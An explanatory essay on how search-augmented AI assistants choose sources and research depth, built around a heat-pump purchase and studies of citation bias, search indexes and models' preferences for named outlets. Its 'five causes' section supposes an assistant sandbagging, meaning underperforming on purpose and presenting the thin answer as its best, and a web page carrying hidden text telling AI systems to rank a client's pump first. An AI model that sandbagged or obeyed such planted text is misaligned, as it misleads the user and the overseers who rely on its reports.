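# Misalignment or incompetence: why an AI's choice of sources and depth of research can fail its user

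## How does an AI assistant choose its sources and decide when to stop looking?

A search-augmented assistant is a language model that queries a search tool, reads some of the results and writes an answer, usually with citations. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek all do this for some questions. The assistant chooses which sources to read and when to stop. It also decides its research depth, which is how many relevant leads it follows and how well it checks them before answering. The user sees little of this process and mostly gets a few paragraphs with links.

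These choices may not serve the user. The possible causes range from a lack of ability to the system having goals of its own, and they call for different fixes and different levels of concern. They are hard to tell apart because very different causes can leave the same evidence.

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant which of two heat pumps to buy. The assistant searches, opens three pages, recommends one pump and links to all three. The pages belong to the maker of the recommended pump, the maker of the other pump, and a retailer that stocks both, so every source has something to sell.

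Everything on those pages may be true, but sellers have little reason to publish how pumps perform after installation. Brudermueller, Potthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of energy efficiency of heat pumps in residential buildings*, analysed sensor data from 1,023 pumps in Central European homes. In use, 17% of the air-source units fell short of European efficiency standards, about 10% of all the systems were oversized, and the best systems were two to three times as efficient as the worst. All the pumps came from one manufacturer, so the percentages may not apply to other brands. Still, such a wide spread within one manufacturer's products suggests that sizing and settings deserve at least as much of the homeowner's attention as the two brochures.

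Answers like the heat-pump one are common in some markets, though how unusual they are depends on the product. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about US home internet to three AI search engines, most of them daily for 90 days. ChatGPT, running a small model, sent 64% of its citations to the internet providers' own websites. When it cited anything, it cited just under three pages on average. If each citation were an independent draw, roughly a quarter of those answers would cite only providers (0.64 cubed is 0.26). The true share is probably higher, since the citations in one answer come from the same few searches. Gemini, on the same subject, cited ten pages per answer, 83% of them from third-party sites. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), however, found mostly commercial sources in its count of 149,912 citations on brand questions,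 with 75% going to the commercial pages of companies other than the brand in question.

### The parties and the training

The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer offers the model to users in a product, and may be the same company. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a retailer that builds a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model is only a deployer, although OpenAI's documents call it a "developer". The user asks the question. Everyone else whose words reach the model is a third party, including the heat-pump makers and the firms they pay to get their pages noticed. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for the parties whose instructions the model should heed. A third party is not a principal, though its interests may matter.

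The deployer instructs the model through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. Users usually cannot see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its own models, warns that users may not know system prompts exist and may have different goals from the business that wrote them.

A model's habits come from training. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model learns facts this way, along with looser associations, such as which brand names often appear near the word "reliable".

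Later, during reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt earns a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can only approximate what the developer wants, because nobody knows how to write "good research" as a formula. The textbook chapter *Misalignment Risks* describes an assistant that is rewarded for satisfying users and might therefore learn to tell them what they want to hear.

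### One request, step by step

Most research assistants now run the same loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, write. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes them as converging on it. When the model generates a request to a tool, software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. When the model generates text that ends its turn, the user receives that text as the answer. In this basic design, the assistant stops searching when the model writes an answer instead of another search request, so it needs no separate component with its own rule for when to stop.

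The loop starts with the assistant interpreting the question. "Which is better?" might mean cheaper to run, quieter or longer-lasting, and the assistant does not know how big the house is. If it treats the question as a comparison of specifications, the sales pages already contain the answer, and this interpretation has done much of the damage before any search.

An assistant must also decide whether to search at all, and models differ enormously in how often they do. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Instructions explain part of such gaps. When the researchers gave o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the search instructions from a leaked copy of GPT-5.3-chat's system prompt, the number of prompts it searched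 for fell from 634 to 478. That is still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's figure, so the model's tendencies had more effect than the instructions.

Searching did not reliably improve answers. On the prompts where each model had chosen to search, switching search off cut GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5 but slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's, from 3.29 to 3.41. These scores came from an automated grader that was within one point of human raters only 67% to 77% of the time, so the small Claude difference is weak evidence, though the GPT difference is large enough to take seriously.

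Next the assistant writes its queries. Nearly 80% of the user prompts that Amani and colleagues examined were longer than about 20 words, while almost all the resulting queries were shorter than 15, so details get lost. A homeowner may mention a draughty house with small radiators, but the query may contain only two model names and the word "comparison". The wording then affects which sources the assistant finds and cites. Chen and Koudas found that pages whose titles and paragraphs closely match the questions people ask receive more citations than other pages on the same website. Sellers write pages that name both models, but the homeowner's query would probably never bring up a field study of a thousand pumps that names neither.

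The search engine answers each query with a ranked list from its index, the stored collection of pages it can return. In the real conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from 613 volunteers, ChatGPT gathered about 43 addresses per prompt and DeepSeek about 14. Those addresses make up most of the candidate pool, all the documents the assistant could have opened for the question. The search results can strictly limit what the assistant cites. When Chen and Koudas replayed their questions, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned.

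The assistant then opens and judges pages. The research agent in *DeepPlanner* (2025) receives ten results per query, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. It opens the ones that look promising, reads a first segment, notes what is relevant to the query and then either reads on or leaves. An agent like this picks pages by their snippets, and it can leave a page before reaching the paragraph about noise in cold weather. It also has to judge who is behind each page. Amani and colleagues found that assistants tend to cite sites with a better Tranco rank than the search results as a whole, which they describe as a preference for more authoritative sources. But Tranco ranks websites by popularity, and a big manufacturer's website can be very popular.

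Then the assistant searches again or stops. The best large-scale record of this is *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), which studied 14.44 million requests from automated agents to a search service for researchers. Nearly half of the 3.97 million sessions consisted of a single query, and 90% of the longer ones ended within ten queries. In more than 90% of sessions, the agent asked for one, five or ten results per query, and it almost never changed that number during a session, which suggests that somebody had hard-coded it. Agents issued a near-duplicate of the previous query 32% of the time, which mostly fetches the same documents again. They narrowed the query 22% of the time and broadened it only 9% of the time.

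It would have helped the homeowner to broaden the search by dropping the model names and asking what goes wrong with heat pumps in general. It is unclear whether the agents in these logs needed to broaden their searches, because the logs don't record which answers were right, and a session with only one query may have started from an easy question.

Last, the assistant writes its answer and cites sources. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and looked for support for each. Search results that the answer never cited supported between 14% and 53% of the claims, depending on the platform and setting, and more than 15% had no support in anything the search had returned. A list of links therefore doesn't show everything that shaped an answer. A brand name that the model learned in pretraining might have influenced the heat-pump recommendation more than any of the three pages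 did. The assistant could at least tell the homeowner that all three pages came from sellers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026.

### What counts as serving the user

Calling the answer bad for the homeowner requires a view of the homeowner's interests. *Misalignment Risks* illustrates the options with the command "fetch coffee". A system could follow the literal words, or it could follow the meaning and bring the coffee the way the person likes it. It could go further and suggest tea because coffee would be unhealthy, or act for the person's good whatever the command was.

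The literal request is too low a standard here, because the assistant met it just by naming a pump when the homeowner asked which one to buy.

Aiming for the person's wider good has the opposite problem. An assistant that instead researched whether the homeowner should insulate the loft first, or move somewhere smaller, would be overruling the person it works for, and nobody could say when it had done enough research.

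The right standard for the assistant, and the one used from here on, is the intention behind the request, including what the homeowner would plainly have wanted but didn't spell out. Harvey (2026), in *5 common heat pump buying mistakes*, written for the watchdog Consumer NZ, warns buyers about unreliable brands, the wrong size and noise, among other things. Someone choosing a heat pump wants to avoid those problems whether or not they mention them. The developers' own rules support this standard. OpenAI tells its models to consider the underlying intent of an instruction as well as its wording, and Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to the goal behind it. They also want the model to weigh the user's long-term wellbeing, which goes beyond the standard used here.

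It can be hard to tell how much research a user wants. Some people want a quick recommendation and would be annoyed to wait ten minutes for it. Applying the test fairly means considering how much checking this user would want, given the stakes and the time it takes. Reading three sales pages isn't enough when the user is buying a heating system that will last for years.

Researchers call an AI intent-aligned if it tries to do what a given person wants, whether or not it succeeds. If an assistant fails to do what the user wanted, that does not by itself show that the assistant was trying to do something else.

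### Five causes, one transcript

At least five different causes could have produced the homeowner's answer.

1. A capability limit is something the system cannot do, even when it is instructed and motivated to do it. The assistant may be unable to recognise the retailer's "buying guide" as advertising, or to think of a query that would turn up field measurements. The limit can also sit in the search tool: if the index holds nothing but sellers' pages, a brilliant researcher would come back with the same links.
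2. A training artifact is a habit that training produced without anyone intending it. Perhaps tidy answers with three citations earned full reward, whoever had written the pages. This assistant could look further, and would if the user pressed it, but by default it stops at three.
3. The deployer's instructions can ask for something the user would not want. A system prompt might tell the assistant to rely on partner retailers, or allow it one search per question to save money.
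4. Third-party manipulation is steering by someone who is neither the user nor the deployer. A marketing firm may have shaped the pages around the queries that assistants write, or hidden a line of text in one of them that tells AI systems to rank its client's pump first.
5. The system may have goals of its own, which no developer, deployer or user meant it to have. It might then practise sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on purpose, and pass the thin answer off as its best. It is hard to see why a model would care about heat pumps in particular, but a general aim of doing as little as possible on work that nobody checks would be enough.

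All five causes produce the same log, with the same search, the same three pages and the same recommendation. Reading the log more closely does little to tell them apart, because the evidence that distinguishes them is elsewhere, in the system prompt, the results the assistant passed over, what training rewarded, and how the assistant behaves when someone changes one of these and asks again. People also disagree about which of the five should be called misalignment.

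The causes can work together. A marketing firm's page is more likely to influence a model that cannot recognize advertising or never learned to look for it. A deployer's limit of one search does no harm if that search happens to return an independent test.

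## How much of an assistant's source bias comes from the search engine behind it?

An assistant can link only to pages that its searches return. If a search returns forty sellers' pages and one independent test, a model that picks among them at random will mostly cite sellers, so it inherits the bias of its search results. It is hard to measure how much of an assistant's bias is inherited, because most audits compare its citations with Google's first page of results, which many assistants never receive.

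### How a search engine narrows the choice

A search engine builds its index with a crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links, and website owners can block it. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page from August 2026, a website must allow the company's crawler to be eligible for its search results. Google lets owners opt out of AI use separately, so a site that blocks a bot called Google-Extended stays in Google Search but withdraws its pages from Gemini.

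For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, Gemini 2.5 Flash and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its ordinary results. Twenty-one popular publishers appeared for at least 20 queries in both Google Search and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's citations. All 21 block Google-Extended. They include Reuters, the BBC, Nature and Consumer Reports, which tests household products. If the homeowner asks Gemini about heat pumps, it probably can't cite Consumer Reports, however well it judges sources.

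Publishers can also license their content. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in 2024, it said the product used outside search providers and content supplied directly by partners, including the Associated Press and the Financial Times. There is some evidence that licensed partners don't crowd out other publishers. Search Engine Journal reported on 1,249 ChatGPT answers that the French consultancy Resoneo captured in July 2026. In those answers, OpenAI's own index served pages from hundreds of outlets without a deal in the same way as pages from licensed partners. Resoneo collected the answers through its own browser extension, so they may not represent typical use.

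The query narrows the choice of sources further. ChatGPT typically rewrites a request into one or more targeted queries, and it may use information it has stored about the user. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". When two people type the same question, ChatGPT can therefore be choosing from different search results.

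The engine then ranks the matching pages and returns the top few. In the logs that Ning and colleagues studied, agents nearly always requested ten results or fewer. A field study of heat pumps that ranks fortieth is in the index, but an agent that requests ten results won't see it unless it writes a different query.

Microsoft, which sells access to a search index, argues that the material an assistant retrieves for an answer can't be better than the index it comes from, PPC Land reported. This is true of the assistant's links, but its answers can also include products the model names from memory. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o search snippets and asked it to rank products and brands. On average, 16% of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the snippets. For SUVs, the figure was 3% for Honda and 73% for Infiniti. A better index would therefore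 improve the homeowner's links but might not change which pump the assistant recommends.

### Which engine each assistant uses

Google's assistants use Google Search. AI Overviews combine a custom Gemini model with Google's ranking systems, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), and the Gemini model can call Google Search as a tool. Microsoft's Copilot uses Web IQ, a search service built on the Bing index. Grok reportedly uses no outside provider, according to Zhang, Ye and colleagues in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025).

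Fortune (2024) reported that an OpenAI vice president had named Bing as one of ChatGPT's search engines, but that the company did not name the others. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale*, from June 2026, says that the infrastructure behind Web IQ powers both ChatGPT and Copilot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that searches from business and university accounts may go to Bing, while healthcare accounts do not use it.

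Peec's *ChatGPT built its own search index* describes a field in data from ChatGPT's servers that labelled each search result with its origin, a level of detail the help pages don't give. The field was visible from 21 May to 21 July 2026 and had four values. "Labrador" referred to OpenAI's own index, and the other three referred to outside services that scrape search results, or copy them automatically from another company's pages. Peec, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, counts at least eight outside providers.

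The mix of search sources differs between free and paying users. Search Engine Land reported that the free "Think" mode got 74.7% of its results from OpenAI's index and 3.1% from scraped Google web results. The paid "Thinking" mode got 75.3% from scraped Google and the rest from OpenAI's index. At medium effort, the two modes retrieved about the same number of pages. A free user and a paying user could ask the same question and get answers from largely different collections of pages.

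The labels did not mention Google, so the investigators had to work out where the scraped results came from. Resoneo (2026) found that Google's and Bing's results barely overlapped on the test queries, so when ChatGPT returned pages that only Google listed, they almost certainly came from Google. Peec's product chief chose a website with no search traffic and asked only ChatGPT about it on particular days, and Google's statistics for the site jumped on those days. Both firms have a commercial interest, but their methods are independent and led to the same conclusion.

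### What the audits found

In the broadest comparison, Zhang and colleagues put 55,936 queries to six AI search engines (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode) and to Google and Bing. The queries came from trending topics in July and August 2025, related questions that Google suggested, and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora. On average, the AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer, while a traditional results page listed 10.3. Of all the domains in the data, 37% appeared only in the AI engines and 38% appeared in both AI and traditional engines.

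The 37% counts websites rather than citations, so a blog that one engine cited once counts as much as Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews in spring 2026 and found that 56% of the cited sites appeared only once in 40 days. The share of citations that go to sites unique to AI engines could therefore be far below 37%.

The new sites did not make the AI engines more reliable by Zhang and colleagues' measures. On a credibility scale from −10 to 10, Bing averaged 4.38 and Google 2.54. Four of the AI engines fell between them, and ChatGPT (2.48) and Gemini (2.16) scored slightly below Google. All eight engines leaned somewhat left, with Google closest to neutral at −0.53 and Grok furthest left at −1.25. But the ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers mainly news sites and gives Wikipedia −0.9. Wikipedia made up about a third of all the rated citations, so an engine's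 average depends heavily on how often it cites Wikipedia. A reader who considers Wikipedia more credible than that rating implies has little reason to rely on the ranking.

Xu and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different rating, which combines the judgements of experts and ordinary people. On a scale from 0 to 1, sites cited by AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for sites on the first page of results for the same queries. The two audits studied different products with different ratings, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Neither audit helps the homeowner much. The ratings Xu and colleagues used covered only 60% of the Overviews' citations, and company websites were among the most common gaps.

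For shopping, the best evidence is *Navigating the Shift*, by Chen and colleagues in Nick Koudas's group at the University of Toronto, which also ran the home-internet study. They gave four AI systems and Google 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones. They measured each system's overlap with Google's top ten as the number of websites in both lists divided by the number in either. The average was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity. GPT-4o shared no websites with Google on more than half of the requests.

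An assistant that cites only three websites scores at most 30% on this measure, even if all three are among Google's ten. But short lists don't explain GPT-4o's 4%, because it cited between six and seven pages per query in a similar test in the same paper.

The group also reported, in *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), that AI search has a "systematic and overwhelming" bias towards "earned" media, meaning independent reviews and journalism, over brands' own pages and social media. The later numbers, from 300 queries about consumer electronics, support only part of this claim. Independent outlets made up 65% of Claude's citations and 57% of GPT-4o's, compared with 41% of Google's results, while social media made up 1% of Claude's citations and 34% of Google's results. But brands' own pages also had a larger share in every AI system than in Google. They made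 up 26% of Google's results, 46% of Gemini's citations and, by subtraction, about 35% of Claude's and GPT-4o's.

The kind of question mattered even more. The AI systems gave 59% to 86% of their citations to independent outlets when the query compared products, and 52% to 68% to brands when it was about buying. The homeowner's question could become either kind of query, depending on whether the assistant searches for "best heat pump" or "buy heat pump".

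*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found the same shortage of social media with 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. GPT-4o-mini with search took 0.1% of its citations from social platforms, compared with 13.4% for ordinary Google results, and relied far more on encyclopedias and other reference works. The model's tendency to favor other sources could cause this, and so could a search index with few social media pages. For instance, several large social networks block Google-Extended, and Gemini never cites them.

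### What low overlap rules out

The overlap between assistants' sources and Google's first page is low, so assistants aren't simply copying that page. But an assistant could depend entirely on a search engine and still show low overlap if it uses a different engine, reads further down the results or searches with different words.

The most useful measure comes from Grossman and colleagues, who compared ranked lists of sources on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), giving more weight to the top-ranked sources.

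| Lists compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Google Search, same query twice | 0.86 |
| AI Overviews, same query twice | 0.69 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.52 |
| Google Search and AI Overviews | 0.23 |
| Google Search and Gemini | 0.21 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.15 |
| Google Search and Bing | 0.14 |

Results vary randomly between runs, especially for Gemini, but far too little to explain the low figures. Surprisingly, the last row shows that Google and Bing, two ordinary search engines with no model choosing among their results, overlap less with each other than Google does with either AI product. An assistant that copied Bing's first page would look just as unlike Google. GPT-4o's 4% overlap with Google is therefore very weak evidence about GPT-4o's own judgement unless one knows which engine it searched. The Bing comparison used only 100 queries, though Resoneo also found a gap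 between the two engines.

A different index can't explain why AI Overviews cite different sources from Google's ordinary results, since Google's own systems supply both. A good part of the difference comes from AI Overviews citing websites that rank lower in those results. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, collected Google's top 100 results for 4,706 queries instead of the usual ten. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from the top ten and 27% from the top 100. So about half of the websites that seemed new were in Google's results, but further down than most people read. These figures overstate the overlap, because they count a website as a match even when the page is different. More than 40% of the exact pages cited were outside the top 100.

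Rewritten queries are the most likely source of the rest. Google can split one question into several related searches and cite the pages that come up most often across them. Search Engine Journal reports that the search-data company Ahrefs favours this explanation, although Google has not confirmed any specific change in how it splits questions. Huang and colleagues found that Google Search and AI Overviews share 68% of their 100 most-cited websites over thousands of queries, but their lists for any single query have little in common. Rewritten queries would also explain this, because both could be searching the same index with different words.

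A time gap between searches also lowers the overlap. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, Google's ordinary results matched the earlier ones only 45% of the time, and the AI Overviews' sources matched only 18% of the time. An audit that collects its two lists weeks apart will therefore find some differences that the model didn't cause.

*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews on topics where bad advice can harm people's finances or health. The Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even among pages with the same search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not in the search results for the user's query. Google may have found those pages with queries of its own, which an outside auditor can't see. If AI-written pages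 happen to match those hidden queries well, the preference comes from the search and not from the model favoring text that resembles its own. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) similarly warns against treating the displayed citations as a full record of what a system retrieved.

### Separating the engine from the model

An auditor could settle much of this by capturing the queries an assistant sends, running them on several engines within the same hour, and keeping the top 100 results from each. This would show whether the cited pages came from another index, from lower in the ranking, or from the assistant's rewording of the user's question. Comparing the citations with everything the assistant retrieved would then isolate the model's own choice.

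Suppose sellers publish 50% of the relevant pages about heat pumps, 70% of the pages the assistant retrieves, and 90% of those it cites. The search then adds 20 percentage points to the sellers' share, and the model's selection adds another 20. If the auditor searches the same engine with the homeowner's original words and sellers publish 60% of the results, the engine accounts for 10 of the search's 20 points, and the assistant's rewording of the question accounts for the other 10. The auditor can only estimate the 50%, because nobody has a complete list of relevant pages, but can measure the effects of the rewording and selection without it.

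Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had returned, so the search engine determines which pages it can cite. ChatGPT may still have plenty to choose from, because it retrieves far more addresses than the three or so pages it cites. If even three of the retrieved pages are independent tests, it could have cited only independent tests. When an answer links only to sellers, the search engine is the full explanation if the search returned no other kind of page. Otherwise, the model's preferences among the retrieved sources also matter.

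The obscure websites in AI answers may also come from the pool of retrieved pages rather than the model's choices among them. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical site cited by each AI engine except ChatGPT was less popular than the typical site cited by Google. Yet Amani and colleagues found that assistants tend to pick the more popular sites from what they retrieve. If both findings hold for the same assistant, its search must be returning less popular sites than Google's first page does. The two studies covered different sets of assistants, so this remains a guess.

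### Who is responsible for an inherited bias

Bias inherited from the search engine doesn't fit under any one of the five causes. It is a capability limit for the model, but a company chose the engine. OpenAI decides which index answers free users and which answers paying ones, and a company that builds a shopping assistant may pick a search service because it is cheap. Users who would have preferred the better index never learn that there was a choice.

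Outsiders also shape the results. Heat-pump makers pay people to get their pages to the top of search rankings, which biases an assistant that uses those rankings even if nobody was targeting it. Independent publishers can unintentionally make the bias worse by blocking an AI company's bot. A publisher like Consumer Reports may only want payment for its work, but its absence means that sellers' pages make up more of what the assistant finds.

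If a bias comes from the search engine, the model did not pass over better sources in its results. It may still have searched badly, since even an excellent index can return nothing but sales pages for a poor query.

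## Do language models favour some sources over others, and is the preference political?

When a search returns both sellers' pages and independent tests, the model decides which to open and cite. It can choose by the pages' content, but also by the source's name, because it learned about well-known companies, journals and newspapers during training. A latent source preference is a tendency to favour a source by name even when the content is the same.

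When researchers show language models the same text under different source names, they find that most models strongly prefer some sources over others. Counting citations can't reveal this preference, because different outlets also publish different articles. In news, models mostly favour left-leaning and centrist outlets over right-leaning ones, but it is much less clear that politics is the reason.

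### The same text under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models from six companies. They had an AI write 25 pairs of news stories, each pair covering the same event in different words, and labelled the two stories with the names of real outlets. The model played a news editor and chose the story with the higher journalistic standards. In parallel tests, it chose between paraphrased research abstracts labelled with journals or conferences, and between identical products labelled with shopping sites. The tests paired each source with every other source equally often, so a source's score is the percentage of comparisons it won.

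A model that ignored outlet names would give every outlet a score near 50%. A model that always followed one fixed ranking would spread the scores evenly from 0% to 100%, a standard deviation of about 29 points. For political news outlets, the standard deviation was 18 points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini and 21 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Outlet names therefore determined a large share of the choices between practically equivalent stories.

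Khan and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger models have stronger preferences. The spread for news outlets was 21 points in the larger Qwen model and 8 in the smaller one, and 19 in Meta's larger Llama model and 11 in the smaller one. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano had a wider spread than the larger GPT-4.1-Mini, and Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model had a wider one than its 12-billion-parameter model. The very smallest models do seem to have weak preferences, but among the others, size doesn't reliably predict the strength of preference, at least for news outlets.

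The preferences also depend on the subject. The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons when its name was on health papers, but only 19% when it was on computer-vision papers. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is sensible, since a medical journal's name is weak evidence of the quality of a paper on image recognition.

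Other results are harder to defend. When the researchers replaced names with credentials, the models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited. But some models preferred news outlets with more social media followers, while others preferred those with fewer. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age depending on whether it was given as a founding year or a number of years. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name and 53% under its X handle, apparently because it didn't connect the two. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by imitating the form of a trusted name.

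What a model says about which sources it trusts doesn't reliably predict which ones it will choose. When given no articles to read, most models ranked news outlets in a nearly fixed order, with a spread close to the maximum of 29 points. When articles were attached, the spread fell and the order could change. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but it gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between articles.

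*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found a similar gap. It gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people and places, each attributed to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers and newspapers over private individuals. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, a model favoured the source it described as less credible. The models couldn't have known these sources from training, so a name that sounds like a newspaper's is enough to gain some trust. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

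Khan and colleagues used small or older models and gave them the texts. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and let them run their own searches for products, hotels and research papers. All twelve models favoured some websites and avoided others. Every model preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer.

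To see how this affects users, Song and colleagues looked at pairs of search results in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. They counted only the cases in which the model selected exactly one of the two. The typical model picked the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred site and the better item came from a site the model tended to avoid. It picked the worse item 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the better item came from the preferred site and the worse item from the avoided one.

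The items may have differed in ways the list of requirements didn't cover, so the researchers also swapped the site names and kept the descriptions the same. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often under a preferred site's name. The effect was 20 points for hotels and 14 for research papers. It was positive for every model in all three areas, though three of the twelve hotel results were too weak to rule out chance.

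Preferences had more effect when information was missing. If a user set a price limit and a listing omitted the price, models sometimes argued that the preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Similarly, if a brochure omits how loud a pump is in winter, a homeowner's assistant could assume that a famous maker's pump is quiet.

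### What the AllSides experiment separates

To test political news, Khan and colleagues used AllSides, a website that presents one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right on each major event. They took 3,855 events and asked each model which of the three articles it would publish on the basis of journalistic standards. These were real articles, so they differed in content and style as well as source. Each model did six versions of the task.

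One version removed the outlets' names, so any lean in the models' choices had to come from the titles and text, unless a model recognised an outlet by its style.

Another version differed only in showing the outlets' names, so any change in the models' choices is the effect of knowing who published each article. Most models shifted noticeably towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. Khan and colleagues say the names strengthened a skew against right-leaning articles, which implies that the models already chose those articles less often when the names were hidden.

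Three versions swapped the outlets' names. In one, the right-leaning outlet's article appeared under the left-leaning outlet's name, and vice versa. The models' choices shifted noticeably with the labels, whereas a model that judged only the text would have kept choosing the same articles. The models still chose right-leaning outlets' articles when these carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. An audit that only counts how often a model picks right-leaning outlets would therefore exaggerate its aversion to right-leaning views, because much of the effect comes from the outlet's name. The swaps hardly changed the smallest models' choices, which is consistent with their weak preferences elsewhere.

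The last version kept the correct names and added the instruction "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources". It also told the model to consider only whether an article was well-rounded and gave evidence for its claims. These instructions did little to reduce the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and in some cases the preference grew.

Khan and colleagues say the instruction failed to override the trust that models place in different sources, but this mostly describes the failure without explaining it. Models do follow instructions about what to look for. When the same researchers asked GPT-4.1-Nano to choose among Amazon sellers, telling it to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%. An instruction to ignore something is different because it doesn't tell the model what to use instead.

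Song and colleagues tested two instructions on products whose listings lacked a price. When they told the models that a shop's web address had no relation to the price, the preferred shop's share of the choices changed by about one point at most. When they told the models that the other shop was usually cheap, the preferred shop's share fell by 7 to 23 points. The first instruction probably had little effect because the shop's name had already affected the model's estimate of the item, and the model had no separate record of that effect to subtract. The second instruction worked, but it replaces one assumption about a shop with another that may be false.

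The instruction in the AllSides experiment was also awkward for the model, which couldn't call the people quoted in an article or check the documents behind it. The outlet's record was therefore relevant evidence about whether to believe the article. Hiding outlets' names would prevent the model from using them, but it would also make it harder for the homeowner's assistant to notice that a "buying guide" came from a retailer.

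### Where the preferences come from

Models don't seem to simply favour the names they saw most often near words of praise. Khan and colleagues searched ten large public collections of training text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", and the counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high.

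This rules out only a crude version of the explanation, because a document accusing Fox News of violating journalistic standards counts the same as one praising it. The companies also don't publish their training data, so the researchers had to use public collections that probably overlap with it. They don't claim to know where the preferences come from.

Some evidence suggests that the later stages of training affect which sources a model favours. Llama-3.1-8B and one of DeepSeek's models started from the same pretrained model and were then trained differently. For political news outlets, the spread was 19 points in the Llama model and 4 in the DeepSeek model.

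Song and colleagues showed one way that training can create a preference. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. In their data, the better answer always recommended the product that met more of the user's requirements, and the products carried the names of invented shops. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the pairs, the trained models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. A 50–50 split produced no preference. Training on balanced pairs also reduced existing preferences. Models that had chosen Amazon over rival shops 54% to 63% of the time chose it about 50% of the time afterwards.

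The preference for a shop in that experiment was a training artifact, a by-product of rewarding good choices. Similarly, if answers that quote Reuters are more accurate on average and therefore earn more reward, a model may learn to favour Reuters even when another outlet's article is just as good. This would explain the preferences in the AllSides experiment without any political aim by the developer, but nobody has shown that this happened.

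### What assistants cite in practice

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) is the largest study of news citations in real use. Yang analysed 366,087 citations from a website where people put questions to two AI search systems and vote for the better answer. The data covers twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets, and the figures below are shares of those news citations.

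| Company | Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High quality, where rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

OpenAI's citations were by far the most concentrated, with 23% going to Reuters and 12% to the Associated Press. This may not reflect the models' own preferences, because the Associated Press and the Financial Times, second and third on OpenAI's list, were supplying content to ChatGPT search as partners.

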